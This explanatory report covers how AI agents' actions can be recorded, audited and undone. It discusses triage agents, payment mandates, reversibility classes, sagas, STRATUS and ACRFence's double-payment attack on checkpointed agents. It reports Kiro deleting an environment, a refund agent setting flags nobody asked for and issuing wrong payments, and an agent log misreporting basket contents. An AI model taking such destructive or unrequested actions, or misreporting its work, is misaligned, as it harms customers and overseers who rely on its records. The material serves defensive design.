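A team at Amazon has built an agent that writes something close to a good handoff record. The team runs the service that carries requests from users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to various AI models. When an alarm goes off, the team's agent works out whether the problem is real, what has broken and who is affected. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, wrote the public account, and Amazon sells the software that the agent runs on.

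*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when one model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a brief on the ticket. It had confirmed that customers were affected, narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, and ruled out the other explanations. The brief ended with a recommended next step and the evidence for it. The engineer on call read the brief, decided whether to escalate the problem or deal with the bug, and typed one sentence.

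Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it. This is the design's best feature, because an engineer who doubts a claim can check it in seconds without trusting the agent's summary. The links also help readers catch many of the errors that Yang and colleagues found. A reader who followed the link behind "deployed and healthy" could have noticed that the health check belonged to the older version.

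The agent may not change the systems it investigates. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and the engineer decides what to do. Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of its tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. The limit on access is much more reassuring than the percentage. The refund agent made 1,500 changes that night, counting payments, emails and flags. If it had also looked up 47,000 facts, 96.9 per cent of its calls would have been reads too.

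In the Cost Explorer outage, Kiro chose to delete an environment, and an engineer's broad permissions let it. The triage agent also uses Kiro, but with narrower access.

The Sunday brief was easier to write than the refund agent's record because the triage agent was reporting a fault it hadn't caused, so it had no changes of its own to list or undo. The alarm that started it had also signaled that something was wrong.

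A brief with good evidence can still mislead by what it leaves out. João Aires's team at Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software company, uses an agent that ranks possible causes, with a confidence level and evidence for each. *Shift-AI*, an article on the team's work, describes a case in which the agent produced a plausible analysis of the wrong service. The fault was in a service that the first one had recently begun to depend on, and nobody had given the agent information about the dependency. An agent's list of unknowns should therefore include the systems it had no access to. People have to keep that part of the list up to date because the agent can't detect what is missing from it. Aires's team also assigns a person to answer for the agent's output.

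### Evidence for a merchant's dispute staff

A handoff record kept inside the company doesn't help outsiders. Suppose a shopper's agent buys a pair of shoes and the shopper later tells her bank that she never approved the purchase. The shop's dispute staff have to answer the bank, but they can't see the agent's log because the agent belongs to somebody else.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to provide evidence through signed mandates. A mandate is a digital document showing what the shopper authorised, with a cryptographic signature that lets others detect any later change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

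If the shopper is present, the process works like this:

1. The shop signs a description of the basket, including the price, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent passes the details to a screen that no language model controls. The shopper sees the final purchase there and signs both mandates.
3. The shop checks that the mandate carries a hash of the same basket. A hash is a short code computed from the contents, so a change to the shoes or the price would produce a different one.
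4. The shop and its payment processor each return a receipt that refers to the mandate they received.

If the shopper will be away, she signs limits in advance, such as "running shoes, size 8, under $150". The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the shop checks that purchase against her limits. AP2 requires ordinary program code to do this check, even if the shop uses an AI agent, because a language model might accept something it shouldn't.

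In a dispute, staff can recompute the hash to confirm that the mandates and receipts belong together, which gives them evidence of what the shopper and the other parties saw. PayPal calls this "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants. Merchants would be far better off than they usually are with an unknown agent, when staff have only an order and a card number and don't know what anyone asked for.

The evidence shows that a purchase was authorised, not that the shopper wanted it. If the agent buys ugly shoes in size 8 for $149, the mandate supports the shop. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) similarly criticises the records for not helping a shopper whose agent buys something she didn't approve. She may have a fair complaint against whoever supplied the agent, but AP2 doesn't settle it.

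The shop can hold the Checkout Mandate, while the agent and the payment companies hold the Payment Mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long each must keep its documents, and it has no automatic way for one party to request the other's. A dispute worker could therefore spend days asking for evidence they know exists.

Other groups are working on related records. EMVCo, which maintains standards for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent agreed to before a purchase and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. The record could settle arguments about whether a ticket was refundable.

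AP2 is for purchases, so it would not have covered the refund agent. A similar mandate from the returns manager might have, if it had limited the agent to 50 refunds a night of up to $60 each. The payment company could then have rejected the 51st refund. Without the nightly limit, the mandate would only have proved that the retailer authorised all 400 refunds.

### Long logs and personal data

An obvious objection to keeping full logs is that nobody will read them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web and displays every step. They found the display long, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. On a task about the price of aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering a pizza believed a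 log entry that showed the agent adding three items to the basket, when the basket held only two.

The usual reply is to put a short record on top and keep the full log below it for anyone who needs it. Software can do much of the log searching. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes scanners, automated tools that look for patterns in logs while an agent is running or afterwards. At the retailer, a scanner could pick out every tool call that changed something and skip the lookups.

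A better display only partly solves the problem, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, and tested it on another twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was small, and its participants were checking answers to questions, not repairing damage. Still, a tidy handoff record could well give a tired engineer the same false confidence. She should compare a few entries with the payment system before she relies on the rest, particularly if the record looks complete.

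The other objection is privacy. A full log of the refund agent's overnight work would contain 550 customers' names, purchases and reasons for returning things, some of them medical or embarrassing. It could also expose staff, because a log of what an agent did for an employee partly records what the employee did. Shi and DiFranzo warn that more detailed logs can widen surveillance without making it easier for an affected person to get a correction.

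They recommend collecting only what somebody will need, limiting who can see it and deleting it after a set time. The claim number also helps here, because the engineer can repair flags and trace payments using claim and payment numbers alone. Only the support worker needs to see the customer's name. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports use redacted logs, with the full version available to investigators on request. Similarly, under AP2 the agent shows a shop only those of the shopper's limits that apply to the purchase.

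The hardest choice is how long to keep the full log. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period that an investigation can extend, and they noted in 2025 that Anthropic's default was 30 days. Complaints can take longer than that. Jake Moffatt sent Air Canada his screenshot 86 days after the chatbot misinformed him, so an airline that deleted chats after 30 days would no longer have had its own copy. But he had first applied for the reduced fare within a week. If that application had automatically preserved his chat, the airline could still have deleted everyone else's on schedule. The retailer could likewise preserve the log for any claim that a customer disputes. It should preserve the logs for the 150 people it wrongly refused without waiting for them to call.

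## Which actions can be undone, and what must be recorded first?

An engineer who has just stopped an agent needs to know which of its changes she can reverse, and until when. She can't always work this out after the run, because some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. The team deploying the agent therefore has to prepare a reversibility record in advance for each kind of action, stating whether and how it can be undone, who can undo it, and by when.

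Shi and DiFranzo recommend describing an undo by its consequences. A list of undo commands isn't enough, because restoring an old file does not retract software the company has already released. They also argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs.

Research on agents has paid little attention to undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Many of the others may not need it, because an agent can overwrite an outdated plan or a wrong guess about a user's tastes. Rollback matters more when an agent changes something like a customer record.

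### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, and a program that assigns a class to each tool call before the call runs. Each class comes with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Looking up an order |
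| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then tell someone | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to an account |
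| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone | Sending private data to an outsider |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the complete earlier state.
2. The actor can write that state back with the access it already has, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

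An audit log can meet the first condition but not the others. If the log shows a customer's old address but only a database administrator can restore it, the change is hard for anyone else to undo. An action's class therefore depends on who is trying to undo it. The deploying team might be able to reverse a change in seconds when a support worker can't reverse it at all, so a record marked only "restorable" could mislead the support worker.

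Each call gets its own class, because the same tool can be harmless with one set of inputs and destructive with another. For example, a file editor in preview mode changes nothing. If a call has several effects, its class is that of the worst one, and a call the program doesn't recognise gets R4. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against lowering a class merely because a command looks safe. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

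The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. An agent that wrongly cancels 10,000 bookings may hurt more people than one that sends a single unwanted email, even if the company can compensate for every cancellation. The classes also apply only when the tool works properly, so they don't cover a refund tool that pays twice by accident.

Asking for approval takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That was only nine more requests than under a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. The extra requests came from treating web access as a possible leak once an agent has read private data. In 29 recorded attacks where the harmful action was identifiable, this version would have paused all 29 actions, while the simpler rule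 would have paused 18. That difference depends entirely on how one treats web access, and the recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

### Saving the old state

Prior-state capture means saving the state an action will change before the action runs, which can make an otherwise irreversible change restorable. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a framework for several agents working on the same live systems, explains that the timing matters because the contents of a deleted database can't be reconstructed from the command that deleted it.

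In CoAgent, each tool has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database's structure and rows. "Exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. No reverse script can recall an email or a payment, so developers mark tools that send them as unrecoverable, and the framework delays their use until every agent ahead of the one calling the tool in the order has finished.

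CoAgent deletes its saved copies when the agent's session commits its work. This is reasonable for resolving conflicts between agents, but it wouldn't have helped the retailer's engineer. The refund agent's session ended at 04:10 and she arrived at about seven, so the old flag values would have been gone. A deploying team should keep copies for at least as long as people take to notice a mistake, which could easily be a week for a refused refund.

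Waghmare and Sufi require a team that relies on capture to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The software must confirm that the capture worked before it lets the call run. If the capture fails, the action returns to its original class.

Without that last rule, a failed capture would leave an action with neither a backup nor human approval. Suppose an agent may overwrite files without asking because a backup program copies them first. If the backup disk is full and the overwrite still counts as restorable, the agent destroys the only copy, and the engineer finds out when she looks for the backup. In a test with four files, the program rated every edit R4 when capture was unavailable, and none of the edits ran.

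Capture can restore only what somebody copied. Restoring a saved file doesn't reverse a payment or an automatic email that the edit triggered. The deploying team has to make the backup and check that it is complete, because the program does neither. PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with the volume they protected, so the copy should be somewhere the agent can't delete it.

### What tools disclose about themselves

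A deploying team might hope to read the class off the tool's own description. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. It lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning if "yes" | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | Yes |
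| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | Yes |

The assumptions are sensibly cautious, but no hint indicates whether an action can be undone, how, or until when. For example, a developer could honestly mark an email-sending tool as non-destructive because sending an email only adds something, even though the email may be impossible to recall.

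A hint can also be false. The protocol's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog in March that a tool marked read-only might still delete a user's files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should enforce it elsewhere. Many tools had no hints, and the maintainers knew of no client (the application that connects an agent to its tools) that showed the hints to people when asking for approval. Several proposals for richer descriptions were open at the time. A company that runs both the agent and its tools could already store its reversibility records in a free-form field that the protocol provides.

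Waghmare and Sufi have compiled a public registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They rate 333 of the tools R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). Irreversible tools make up 21 per cent of the registry and 57 per cent of the tools that change anything. These figures count the tools available, not how often agents use them. The ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and checking them by running the tools would take much more work.

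Waghmare and Sufi could compare the draft class for 481 tools with the class that a fixed rule derived from each tool's hints. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The class derived from the hints was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. The rule never produces R2, the class for compensable actions, so the two had to differ for all 13 comparable tools listed as compensable in the registry.

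Of the 118 differences, 61 would change whether an agent asks for approval. For 41 tools, an agent relying on the hints would ask for approval that the registry doesn't require. For the other 20, it would go ahead without approval that the registry requires, and ten of those are marked read-only but rated irreversible in the registry. A deploying team that trusts the hints should look at those tools first, although a disagreement doesn't show which side is right.

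The draft ratings also have problems. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and gave a class to 148. His class matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. This agreement rate of about 51 per cent understates agreement across the registry, because the sample deliberately included every tool rated R1 or R2, where judgement is most difficult. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises agreement to about 74 per cent.

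The result for the restorable class is more worrying. Of the 31 tools the draft called restorable, Sufi agreed on one. He rated 15 compensable, ten hard to recover and five irreversible. Reviewers can differ over whether an outsider might notice a change, or who would have to carry out the recovery. Agents may use restorable tools without asking, so a team should probably require the most evidence for this label.

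The review doesn't show how accurate the registry is. Sufi helped write the paper, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. It rated a browser search tool R0, overlooking an option that writes results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned to compare three people's ratings but have not done so. Until somebody does, a downstream person should expect two companies to label the same action differently, and read the reasons given for a class as well as its number.

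### When undoing erases someone's work

Even with a perfect copy of the old state, a rollback can erase work that people did after the agent's change.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with an edit to a text file. In some cases a colleague changed the file after the agent did. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

| Later change | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
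|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's edit erased | File left alone | File left alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to find what the agent changed, then removes only those changes. If somebody has since changed the same text, the merge leaves the decision to a person.

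Each result was the same in all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. "Four out of four" therefore shows that the result was repeatable. It doesn't estimate how often restoring a file erases work in an office, which depends on how many people share the file and how long the mistake goes unnoticed.

A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have counted the restorations that erased edits as successes. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work has survived.

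Their experiments with SQLite, a small database program, showed the same thing. An agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state, but also deleted the colleague's row. Even without a colleague's changes, deleting one type of table left an empty internal table behind, which is why the registry lists the tool as compensable and not restorable.

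SQLite also has a rollback command, but it could not undo a change to a row because the tool had already made the change permanent. A better method was to save the old value and write it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This left the row alone if someone else had since changed it, and otherwise undid the agent's change without affecting other people's changes to different rows.

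Git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their code, has a standard way to undo the latest commit, which is a saved set of changes. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, though in the experiment the colleague's file remained on the disk. The registry lists the commit tool as restorable, but a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work was an exception. Undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

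These tests were small, and each change finished before the next began. Nobody has shown what happens if a colleague saves a file while the engineer is restoring it.

Designers of shared editors have dealt with the same problem for years. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) describes a case in which one user turns a rectangle red and another then turns it green. If the first user presses undo, many programs return the rectangle to its original colour, which also removes the second user's change.

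*Baseline* (2025) defines a good undo more strictly, as one that leaves things as they would be if the unwanted step had never happened and all the later ones had. Undoing an old change to a value that somebody has since replaced should therefore have no effect. But later steps may depend on the unwanted one. If the retailer's software refused a customer's next claim because of the refund agent's flag, restoring the flag's earlier value would not reverse that refusal.

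*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a media editor shared by people and agents. To remove one old step, the agent reads the project as it was before that step and adds a new change to the current version. This keeps later edits and the full history, so a person can see both the mistake and its repair. An engineer can correct customer records the same way, by adding a new, labelled change.

Having an undo button doesn't guarantee that it will work. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a more elaborate editor. The browsers ran in different set-ups, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they show that a team has to test undo on the system it actually uses.

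### Blocking actions that have no way back

Software could block an agent from taking actions that are hard to reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system. It uses an ontology, here a hand-written description of what each tool changes and which other tool could reverse it. Before an agent makes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it.

Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, the score is the expert's confidence in it. Some inverses count only while a condition holds. A partial compensation loses points for what it fails to restore, so if the expert is 95 per cent confident and the compensation loses a tenth of the value, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Actions that use something up or affect the outside world score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that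 score is below 0.80, so one irreversible step is enough to block a plan.

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service work for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gain was for a small model on the airline tasks, from 0.291 to 0.473. On the shop tasks, the score of a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

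A likely reason for the fall is that POLAR treats returns and exchanges as effects on the outside world. It blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges by gpt-oss-120B alone. Many could have been what the customer wanted, though nobody checked each one. POLAR would probably have stopped the retailer's refund agent from making the 400 wrong payments, but it would also have stopped every correct payment the agent tried to make.

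The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. In one variation, POLAR had no usable undo steps, so it behaved almost like a ban on changes. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. A weak agent that makes many mistakes may do better by doing less. The two models with the best airline scores did worse with POLAR, so there is little reason to expect it to help today's much stronger models. The scores also measure completed tasks and do not directly measure prevented harm.

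A low reversibility score seems more useful as a reason to slow down than to refuse. It could determine which actions wait for a person's approval, or how large a batch the agent may process before somebody checks the results. POLAR has a mode that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues could not verify its results.

### Can a user change the instructions halfway?

A different approach starts from a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent has in its own context, which software can always discard, from what it has changed in the world. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

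- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, as when an agent reads a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

There is no separate class for recovery that depends on another person or company. That distinction matters more to an engineer who has to call the payment company than to a user watching the agent.

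When new instructions arrive, an agent using Zhai and colleagues' method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It goes back to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for what followed where it can, and makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method scored an average of 3.07 out of 5, about as good as starting over (3.17) and better than carrying on without undoing anything (2.78). It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

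Going back to the earliest conflict can still undo good work that came later. If a refund agent got only its 12th and 300th claims wrong, an engineer wouldn't want to reverse everything after the 12th. *REVISE* (2026) therefore describes a system that decides step by step what to undo, and keeps later work when it can prove it is safe to do so.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how flexible it can be. For example, a better model can avoid sending a bad email but can't unsend one that has gone out. The claim follows from their definitions, so it didn't need experiments. It is still good practical advice for a team deploying an agent, because it means they should change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function or putting the irreversible step last.

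Their measure of reversibility is less convincing. They divide the number of tools that are idempotent or reversible by the total number of tools. Suppose the refund agent has six tools. Looking up a claim, reading the policy and setting a flag count as idempotent or reversible, while refusing a claim, sending a refund and sending an email don't, so the ratio is 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least half of the agent's actions should then be hard to undo, but this doesn't follow, because the ratio doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool. It would be 0.5 whether the agent sent one refund in a night or 400.

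### How reversible was the refund agent's night?

The refund agent took four kinds of action, and each belongs to a different class:

| Action | Class | Reason | What the deploying team could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 550 flags | R1, if the software saved the old values | Staff can write each old value back | Save the values and test a restore |
| Refused 150 valid claims | R2 | Staff can reopen each claim and pay the $60 | Let support staff approve these claims |
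| Paid 400 refunds | R3 | Recovery depends on the payment company and possibly the customers | Limit the number of payments per night |
| Sent 550 emails | R4 | Customers have received them | Hold the emails until morning |

The flags can be restored, but only with some care. A flag that says "refund refused" may have replaced a blank or "fraud check pending", so clearing all 550 could cancel a fraud check. The condition that no outsider has seen the change is also insufficient, because the retailer's own software may have read a flag and acted on it overnight.

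A wrong refusal is compensable because the retailer knows how to put it right and roughly what that costs. The $60 was due anyway, so the correction requires only a few extra minutes of staff time and an apology. It won't restore the original situation exactly. For instance, a customer who threw the item away after reading the refusal can't send it back, so the retailer would have to pay her without getting it back.

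The refunds become harder to recover after the payment company's noon deadline for stopping them, because the retailer may then have to ask customers to return the money. Zhai and colleagues would call a settled payment irreversible. R3 seems more accurate here, since some customers may pay the money back, but nobody can promise the finance director how many will.

The schemes disagree most about the email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class a message intended for an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. How much harm a correction repairs depends more on the email's content than either label suggests. It would repair most of the harm from an email that wrongly refuses a customer's own claim, but almost none if the agent had sent her medical reasons for a return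 to a stranger. A team that must choose one class before it knows what the agent will write should choose R4.

Taken literally, the rule for R4 would require a person to approve each of the 550 emails, which defeats the purpose of running the agent overnight. Waghmare and Sufi allow a person to authorise an R4 action, so the returns manager could approve the emails as a batch after checking a sample. The agent would queue them, and she would release them at eight. Until then nobody outside has read them, and deleting the queue undoes them completely. The delay matters little to customers, because few of them read email from a shop at three in the morning. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way.

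Giving each action its own tool also helps. If one tool pays the refund, sends the email and sets the flag in a single call, the whole call is R4 and the team can't hold back the email alone. With three tools, the team can let the agent set flags freely, cap the payments and queue the emails.

### A reversibility record for the flag

The agent wrongly refused a customer's claim, number 30417. The record below covers the flag on that customer's account. The deploying team writes most of the record before the agent first runs. Just before each change, the software fills in the account, the old value and the times.

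| Entry | Record for the flag on claim 30417's account |
|---|---|
| Action | Change the account flag to "refund refused" |
| Class | R1 if the software confirms a saved copy. Otherwise R4, and the software blocks the change. |
| Old value | Blank, saved on Wednesday at 01:12 |
| Location of the copy | Recovery store, where the agent has no write access |
| How to undo it | Write the old value back, but only if the flag still reads "refund refused" |
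| Who can undo it | Support staff for one account. On-call engineer for all accounts in the run. |
| Until when | 14 days after the change |
| If somebody has changed it since | Leave the new value and ask the person who set it |
| What this won't repair | Any decision that staff or software made after reading the flag. The access log lists who read it. |
| Last test | Monday, on ten test accounts, including two that somebody changed after the agent did |

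The instruction to check the flag first comes from the SQLite experiment. This check lets the engineer run one script over all 550 accounts without overwriting a colleague's work from that morning. The script should list the accounts it skipped so that somebody can look at them.

Nobody asked the agent to set flags, so a team that wrote records only for the actions it expected would have missed this one. The team needs a record for every tool the agent can use. If writing one for the flag tool seems like too much trouble, the team can remove the agent's access to that tool.

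The engineer's screen should also show which steps a rollback would restore and mark the effects it can't repair, as *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends for agents that operate ordinary computer screens. A single button labelled "Undo last night's run" would restore the retailer's flags but leave 400 payments and 550 emails in place. A tired engineer might press it, see a green tick and assume the whole run had been undone.

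## How do systems undo an agent's work, and where do they fail?

Most of the methods that agent developers use to undo work were designed decades ago for ordinary programs, which usually report an error when they fail and send the same request when they try again. An agent can make a wrong change without triggering an error, and a restarted agent may send a slightly different request. Both differences make the work harder to undo. The person who needs to undo it may also find that only the team that deployed the agent can do so.

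### Sagas

A database can usually treat several changes as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This is impractical when the changes are to different companies' records, because each company would have to keep its records locked until all the others were ready. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into steps that each take effect immediately. The programmer pairs every step with a compensating step that reverses its effect as far as possible.

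Suppose a shop sells a pair of shoes for $90:

| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the shoes | Release the shoes |
| 2 | Charge the card $90 | Refund $90 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If the courier booking fails, the software refunds the card and then releases the shoes. It has no courier booking to cancel. In general, if step *j* fails, the software runs the compensating steps for *j* − 1, *j* − 2 and so on, back to the first. The reverse order protects the customer. If the software released the shoes first and the refund then failed, the shop could sell them to somebody else while still holding her money.

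The customer's card statement will show a charge and a refund, so the saga hasn't restored the exact starting point. A compensating step can also fail. A person then has to finish the job and needs to know which steps have already run.

The bigger limitation for agents is that a saga compensates only when a step fails. All of the retailer's refund agent's payments went through, so a saga would have left all 400 wrong refunds in place. Prepared compensating steps could still help the engineer the next morning if the deploying team had saved the list of completed steps and given her a way to run the compensating ones.

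### Undo for the people who run a service

*Undo for Operators* (2003), by Aaron Brown and David Patterson, describes an undo system for operators, the people who keep a service running. Its email store logs users' requests before they reach the mail server. When something goes wrong, the operator rewinds the whole store to an earlier time, repairs the fault, and replays the logged requests. If a faulty filter had been deleting messages since Monday, she could return the store to Monday, remove the filter, and replay the mail deliveries logged since then.

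Replay preserves the legitimate work that a plain rollback would erase. A customer who corrected her address this morning would keep the new address, because the system would repeat her request.

But users may already have seen something that the repair changes. If the operator adds a virus filter and replays the week, a message that somebody read on Tuesday may be gone. Brown and Patterson's system looks for such inconsistencies and compensates for them, for example by sending a message that explains the change.

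This design suits a downstream engineer unusually well because she only needs to know a time before the damage happened, not which change caused it. But she can rewind only the data store, so the method could correct a retailer's customer records without reversing its payments at the bank.

### SagaLLM and memory for past actions

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. In its travel example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. If one booking fails, the software cancels the earlier ones under each supplier's rules and replans only the affected part of the trip. It stores each step's inputs, results and dependencies outside the model, because models can lose track of facts in a long conversation.

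Chang and Geng tested this on four scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, friends have to reach a wedding by three o'clock, and at one o'clock an accident triples journey times to and from the airport. The new plan from the model DeepSeek R1 had Pat, a driver, leave for the airport just after one, although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed actions can't be relied on to undo them, which is a good reason to keep the record elsewhere.

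The evidence for SagaLLM itself is weak. Chang and Geng give no success rates, and they write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, even though their results include a workable plan from OpenAI's o1. The problems were also planning exercises, so no agent had to cancel a real booking.

Kang and colleagues later adapted SagaLLM's list of compensating actions into a safety check for simulated customer service agents. Compared with no check, it lowered the average task score in 11 of 18 combinations of model and company, including all six with the two strongest models. The test did not use SagaLLM itself, and a check can prevent harm even when it lowers the task score. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that adding a list of compensating actions will make a capable agent better at its job.

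### STRATUS and its stack of actions

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services. One of them may run up to 20 commands in an attempted repair. Before each change, the software adds an entry to a stack, a list from which the latest entry comes off first. The entry contains the command and the current state of whatever it will affect.

After the attempt, the software calculates how bad the situation is:

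severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × breaches of service targets + *w*₃ × lost capacity

The weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it has risen, or the system has crashed, an undo agent works down the stack and restores each earlier state. In one example, installing a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation brings it back to 15. The undo agent follows the stack without making judgements, so an engineer can predict what it will do.

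STRATUS requires every action to be reversible. It either rejects a destructive command or replaces it with a recoverable one. For example, if the model issues a command to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

Undoing failed attempts made a large difference on a set of 13 simulated failures. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed two in a single attempt, three when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, and nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. Undoing and retrying took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt. On a second benchmark, STRATUS fixed nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on simulated faults disappearing when a component restarted. Chen and colleagues concede that this may not work on real systems.

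These results show that undo helps an agent search for a repair, but not that a person can use it later. STRATUS decides whether to undo based on alerts and other signs of technical trouble. The refund agent set off none, so STRATUS would have treated the night as a success. Its guarantee also depends on every undo being exact, which Chen and colleagues admit is difficult when an application has its own data or interacts with the outside world.

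Evidence from live services is harder to judge. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, finds that several companies use operations agents, but every report on an agent comes from the company that built it.

### GoEX and checking afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check an agent's code beforehand. Their software therefore lets the agent act first and the user undo the result. If an action can't be undone, the user limits the possible damage in advance. She might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but give the agent no access to her bank.

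What GoEX can undo depends on its access. With full control of a database, it can save and restore earlier versions. It has fewer rights in an email service such as Gmail, so Patil and colleagues suggest copying each message before the agent deletes it.

The user who started the agent is the obvious person to operate this undo, but someone else may need it. Suppose a manager's agent deletes a customer's message from a shared inbox and saves a copy on the manager's computer. A support worker looking for the message on Saturday doesn't know the copy exists and couldn't open it if he did.

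### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many coding tools and agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Agent Development Kit, let users return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. This is useful when an agent has taken a wrong approach. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out in *ACRFence* (2026) that restoring the agent does not reverse what it has already done on outside services.

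They describe how a dishonest payee could exploit this:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank pays.
2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends back a faulty response and crashes the agent.
3. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent has no memory of paying, so it sends the request again with a new reference number.
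5. The bank sees a new number, treats the request as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

Banks and other services use such reference numbers, called idempotency keys, to recognise repeated requests. They work for an ordinary program that resends the same number, but a language model may write a different one each time.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. Ten trials of one setup are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs in practice.

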